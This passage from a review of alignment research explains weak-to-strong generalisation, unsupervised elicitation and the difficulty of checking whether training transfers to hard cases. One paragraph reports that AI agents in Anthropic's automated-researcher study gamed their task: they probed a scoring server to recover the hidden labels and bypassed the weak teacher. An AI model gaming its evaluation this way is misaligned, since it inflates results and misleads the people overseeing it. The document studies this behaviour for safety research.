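How much such problems matter depends partly on how hard superalignment is, meaning the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange. Each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky expects superalignment to be beyond current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

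Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as methods, so a better debate protocol would answer only part of it. A company would also have to recognise when the protocol's assumptions fail and act on it. Irving's disagreement does not imply that present methods are good enough. He is one of Bowkis's co-authors, and his own account of prover–estimator debate lists conditions that real arguments may not meet.

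Paul Christiano helped develop both amplification and debate. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to a summary of his interview by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written alignment research to be especially hard to judge.

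## Relying on generalisation where no one can label the hard cases

Critics, decomposition and debate are all meant to produce better labels for hard cases. Because reliable labels for those cases may never exist, another approach is to train the model on whatever people can label, or on no labels, and rely on it to extend the intended concept to the rest. Training on correct labels for easy problems can already improve results on somewhat harder ones. Weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation are more ambitious, because the first uses labels with many mistakes and the second uses no labels.

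### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model, the teacher, as a stand-in for a human supervisor. They fine-tuned the teacher on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels, and measured how much of the performance gap between the teacher and this copy the student closed. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

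| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Change that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Several small steps through models of intermediate size |
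| Preferences between ChatGPT replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its teacher. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label. If the teacher labels a false statement true and the student already leans towards "false", the extra term strengthens that leaning. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding this term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size.

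The poor result on preferences matters most for developers because reward models are trained to predict preferences. If a teacher picked the preferred reply 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels could reach 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to 61.5%. The extra training on replies increased the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They could not explain why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks. They also did not train a policy against the resulting reward models, so the experiment does not show how quickly a policy would exploit the remaining errors.

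With unlimited data, a student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover nothing. The experiments showed early signs of this copying. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 points to the recovery on preferences and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

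That last result may not hold for human teachers. Large models don't practise predicting small models' errors in pretraining, but models trained on human text get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Pretraining text also contains many human-level answers, which may make those answers unusually easy to elicit. To test this second concern, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label photographs for a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels. The stronger model reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so AlexNet's labels recovered about 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore does not depend entirely on having seen answers in pretraining.

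### When a student can correct its teacher

Suppose the true relation between hours of study and exam results is a straight line, and a student model that can only learn straight lines is trained on a teacher model's labels. Those labels vary randomly around a line that is slightly too steep. The best straight line through them removes the random variation but keeps the wrong slope. If the teacher's average squared error is 0.10, with 0.04 from the random variation and 0.06 from the slope, the student's error is 0.06.

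Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this. They call the difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels the misfit, and showed that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

In the example, the misfit is 0.04, which equals the student's gain. The proof uses squared error and assumes that the student finds the best fit among the functions it can learn. Those functions must include the true one and form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for convexity.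 Its analysis also suggests that more confident predictions can help a student outperform its teacher, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct its teacher's errors using similar examples. For instance, a rule might label any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, in which case it learns nothing else. Another student might start from a representation that places reviews with similar meanings close together. If it copies the rule's mistake on "an incredible waste of money", it will probably also misclassify many similar negative reviews, including some that the rule labelled correctly. It therefore fits the rule's labels better overall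 if it classifies that review as negative.

Both accounts imply that the kind of error matters more than the number. A student can remove errors that are hard for it to reproduce, but it will keep a simple, systematic one, like the slope in the first example. If hurried judges favour a tidy layout, a strong model can easily represent that preference, and neither account gives a reason to expect the model to lose it.

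Other theoretical work also finds that training too long is risky. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects labels early in training but can get worse later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also identifies excessive training as a risk, and derives limits on the student from its teacher's accuracy and calibration. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that the student may not need more capacity than its teacher, because a student trained on a limited number of labels may be unable to reproduce its teacher exactly.

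How much a student can improve on its teacher varies widely. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found conditions in a simple kind of network where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would quarter the student's. Under other conditions, the student did not improve on its teacher.

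### AI agents that searched for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on the problem. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was chat preferences. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, they had a method that recovered 97%.

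One of the agents' methods treats each weak label as an unreliable report. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of a given kind, then combines this with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the strong model thinks reply A is better with a probability of 80%, and the teacher, which is right 70% of the time on such examples, chooses B. The probability that A is better is then

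$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

so the student trains on a label that mildly favours A. This method recovered 78% of the gap on chat preferences.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, where a model had to judge whether mathematical answers or programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, where it recovered about twice as much as the researchers' best method. The second recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

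In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the Bayesian method improved results on a set of helpfulness preferences by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the base model's preferences between replies, at least as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. Anthropic calls the Bayesian method the agents' most effective, but it scored 78%, well below the 97% record, so the trial gives little evidence of how the highest-scoring method would do at that scale.

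The agents also tried to cheat. They had no access to the answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Even so, the 97% is higher than it would be on fresh data because submissions were unlimited, and the results on mathematics and code are more informative.

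The search needed a server that held the correct answers. A developer could run a similar search on tasks with known answers and then apply the winning method to tasks without them. But the code and Sonnet results show that a method can fail to transfer even when the new task looks similar.

### Labels that predict one another

Unsupervised elicitation dispenses with the teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. If the labels all follow a concept that the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness, it should be able to guess any one of them after seeing the rest. The score for a set of labels is

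$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose we have four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. If we label only the claims in favour of honesty and correct code as true, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to -0.42. If we instead label only the claims in favour of honesty and hacking as true, the model might give each label a probability of 0.3, and the total falls to -4.82. The first set of labels is much more coherent, and no person had to say which claims were true.

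Predictability alone is not enough, because a model can also predict the labels very well if they are all the same. The contradiction rule prevents this. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, so the four claims cannot all have the same label. Without this rule, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on one of the tasks.

The search starts with random labels for about eight examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it recover from a bad start. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the labels the search found.

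| Task | Accuracy after training on existing labels | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to a GSM8K problem is correct | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Whether an answer repeats a common misconception | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

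People judged the blog posts correctly only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability the available human judges lacked. Its labels also worked better than an equally accurate set with random errors. The researchers suspect ICM's labels more closely match the model's understanding of the task.

Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons without human labels. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so people might have rated the two assistants differently.

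ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the word "sun", and the model was asked only which poem was better. ICM failed because nothing in the instructions or in the model's idea of a good poem favoured poems about the sun. The method can only find concepts that are salient, meaning prominent in what the model has already learned. It can still settle on a coherent set of labels for some other idea of a good poem, and coherence alone would not reveal the mistake.

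### Three challenges for elicitation

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to see what happens when truth is not the most salient concept, when nearly all the training examples have the same label, and when some questions have no correct answer. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which judged each claim without reasoning first.

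| Method | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The model's answer to the question |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Examples that the model labelled itself, with the labels revised over several rounds |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | A probe that gives opposite verdicts to "yes" and "no" versions of a claim |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most |
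| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels for statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| CCS with easy labels | The CCS loss and the number comparisons together |
| Ensembles | Up to 256 random or PCA probes, weighted by agreement or by accuracy on the number comparisons |

The last two rows cover the hopes in the title. Easy labels might exclude irrelevant concepts, and at least one probe in a large ensemble might find the right concept. For comparison, the researchers ran random baselines and versions trained on correct labels.

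The way CCS works shows why a more salient concept is a problem. The probe reads the model's internal activations and assigns a probability of being true to each claim with "yes" after it, $p_+$, and with "no" after it, $p_-$. Its loss is

$$\left(p_+ - (1-p_-)\right)^2 + \min(p_+,\,p_-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when the probe is confident. A probe that assigns 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, while one that assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. If each prompt includes a colleague's opinion about which solution is correct, a probe that assigns 0.95 to whatever matches that opinion has the same low loss as one that detects correct solutions.

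Opinions of this kind lowered the accuracy of most methods on GSM8K solutions by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the opinions had the largest effect because they were the most salient to the model.

More natural features caused more trouble. Each statement in LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, has a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except the PCA ensembles still gave verdicts that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments in a set of online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave verdicts that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

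In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unbalanced data using sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, scoring 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it had trained only on number comparisons. Many methods already scored low when the data were balanced, which the researchers attribute partly to other salient features, such as the length of the sequences.

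Imbalance was not always harmful. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right. The first result surprised the researchers, because training on only one kind of solution should hide the difference between truth and falsehood.

One experiment tested questions without answers by mixing solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems with claims about what governments ought to do. A good method would give very high or low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from mathematics. If a method were equally confident about both, mathematics would account for about 50% of the variation. Every method without correct labels stayed below 60%, although some judged the mathematics well. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal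 answers as correct, and some unsupervised methods had learned only to tell mathematics from politics.

No method was reliable on all three challenges. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning in LIAR but not toxicity in the comments, and the easy-to-hard probe handled unbalanced data only with the larger model. The unsupervised probes also had one advantage in the tests. They do not identify which end of their scale means "true", so the researchers used correct labels to choose the end that gave better results.

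The study did not test ICM, weak-to-strong training or any fine-tuning. Its closest substitute for ICM was bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. ICM had also beaten CCS by 10 to 28 points on ordinary benchmarks, so newer methods may be less weak than the failures of CCS suggest. Some of the data were artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics. But a developer who wants to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice may face all three problems at once. Without correct labels, the developer might learn of a failure only after it had done serious harm.

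### Checking transfer without the answers

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the same difficulty affects any plan to train on a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise than the true task. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A possible proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. Training on this proxy could plausibly help, because good predictions may require a detailed understanding of why models behave as they do.

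Suppose the existing evaluations detect only clumsy lies. An agent that understands honesty and an agent that understands only clumsy lies might both predict 95% of the evaluations' results. Only the first would design a good experiment, but nobody can reliably score the designs, so a developer could not tell a 90% recovery from no recovery.

Performance could also decline between training and use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because developers can keep training on new cases as they arise. But this training would still need a reliable signal.

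One proposed test uses tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot. Non-experts provide the training signal, and experts' judgements, withheld from training, are used to measure how far the model surpasses it. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models. Such a test would expose a method that only copies its supervisors' mistakes. But it could not distinguish a model that has learned what is true from one that has learned what experts believe, since both give the same answers wherever experts are right. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, so a model that did the same would have passed a test they marked. Language models are at real risk of learning what experts believe instead of what is true, because they are trained on a great deal of expert writing.

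Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research projects from after the end of a model's training data. This avoids part of this problem, because later evidence can settle questions that experts used to get wrong. Few such projects exist for a recent model. If an agent reached the right conclusion in 80% of 40 projects, its true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%. Weaker models with older data would provide more cases, but a method that works on them may not work on a stronger model, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4. The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly publish their successes, and questions that stayed too vague to settle have no answer to grade against.

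A theory that predicts generalisation would avoid the need to score the true task. Charikar and colleagues' theorem suggests what such a theory might look like. It uses the misfit, or how much the student disagrees with its teacher, which a developer can calculate without any correct labels. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the student's error must be lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit. But one assumption is that the student can learn the true function. A student that could only learn to sort statements by political leaning would disagree very often with a teacher that judged whether they were true, so the misfit would be large even though the student was worse. Lang and colleagues' condition about similar examples can be checked on a finite sample, but its definition depends on which of the teacher's labels are correct. On a task that nobody can label, a developer would have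 to assume either condition without checking it.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest studying models' internal workings to predict how they will generalise. This might reveal whether a model relies on the intended concept, but such a method can easily pick up the wrong concept, as happened with the probes that found political leaning instead of accuracy.

Finally, developers could use scalable oversight to check how well proxy training had transferred to hard cases. Even if debate is too slow to label a whole training set, they might still use it to judge a few hundred hard cases, which would be enough for an estimate. But if the debate's judges made the same mistakes as the people who labelled the proxy, a failed transfer would look like a success.
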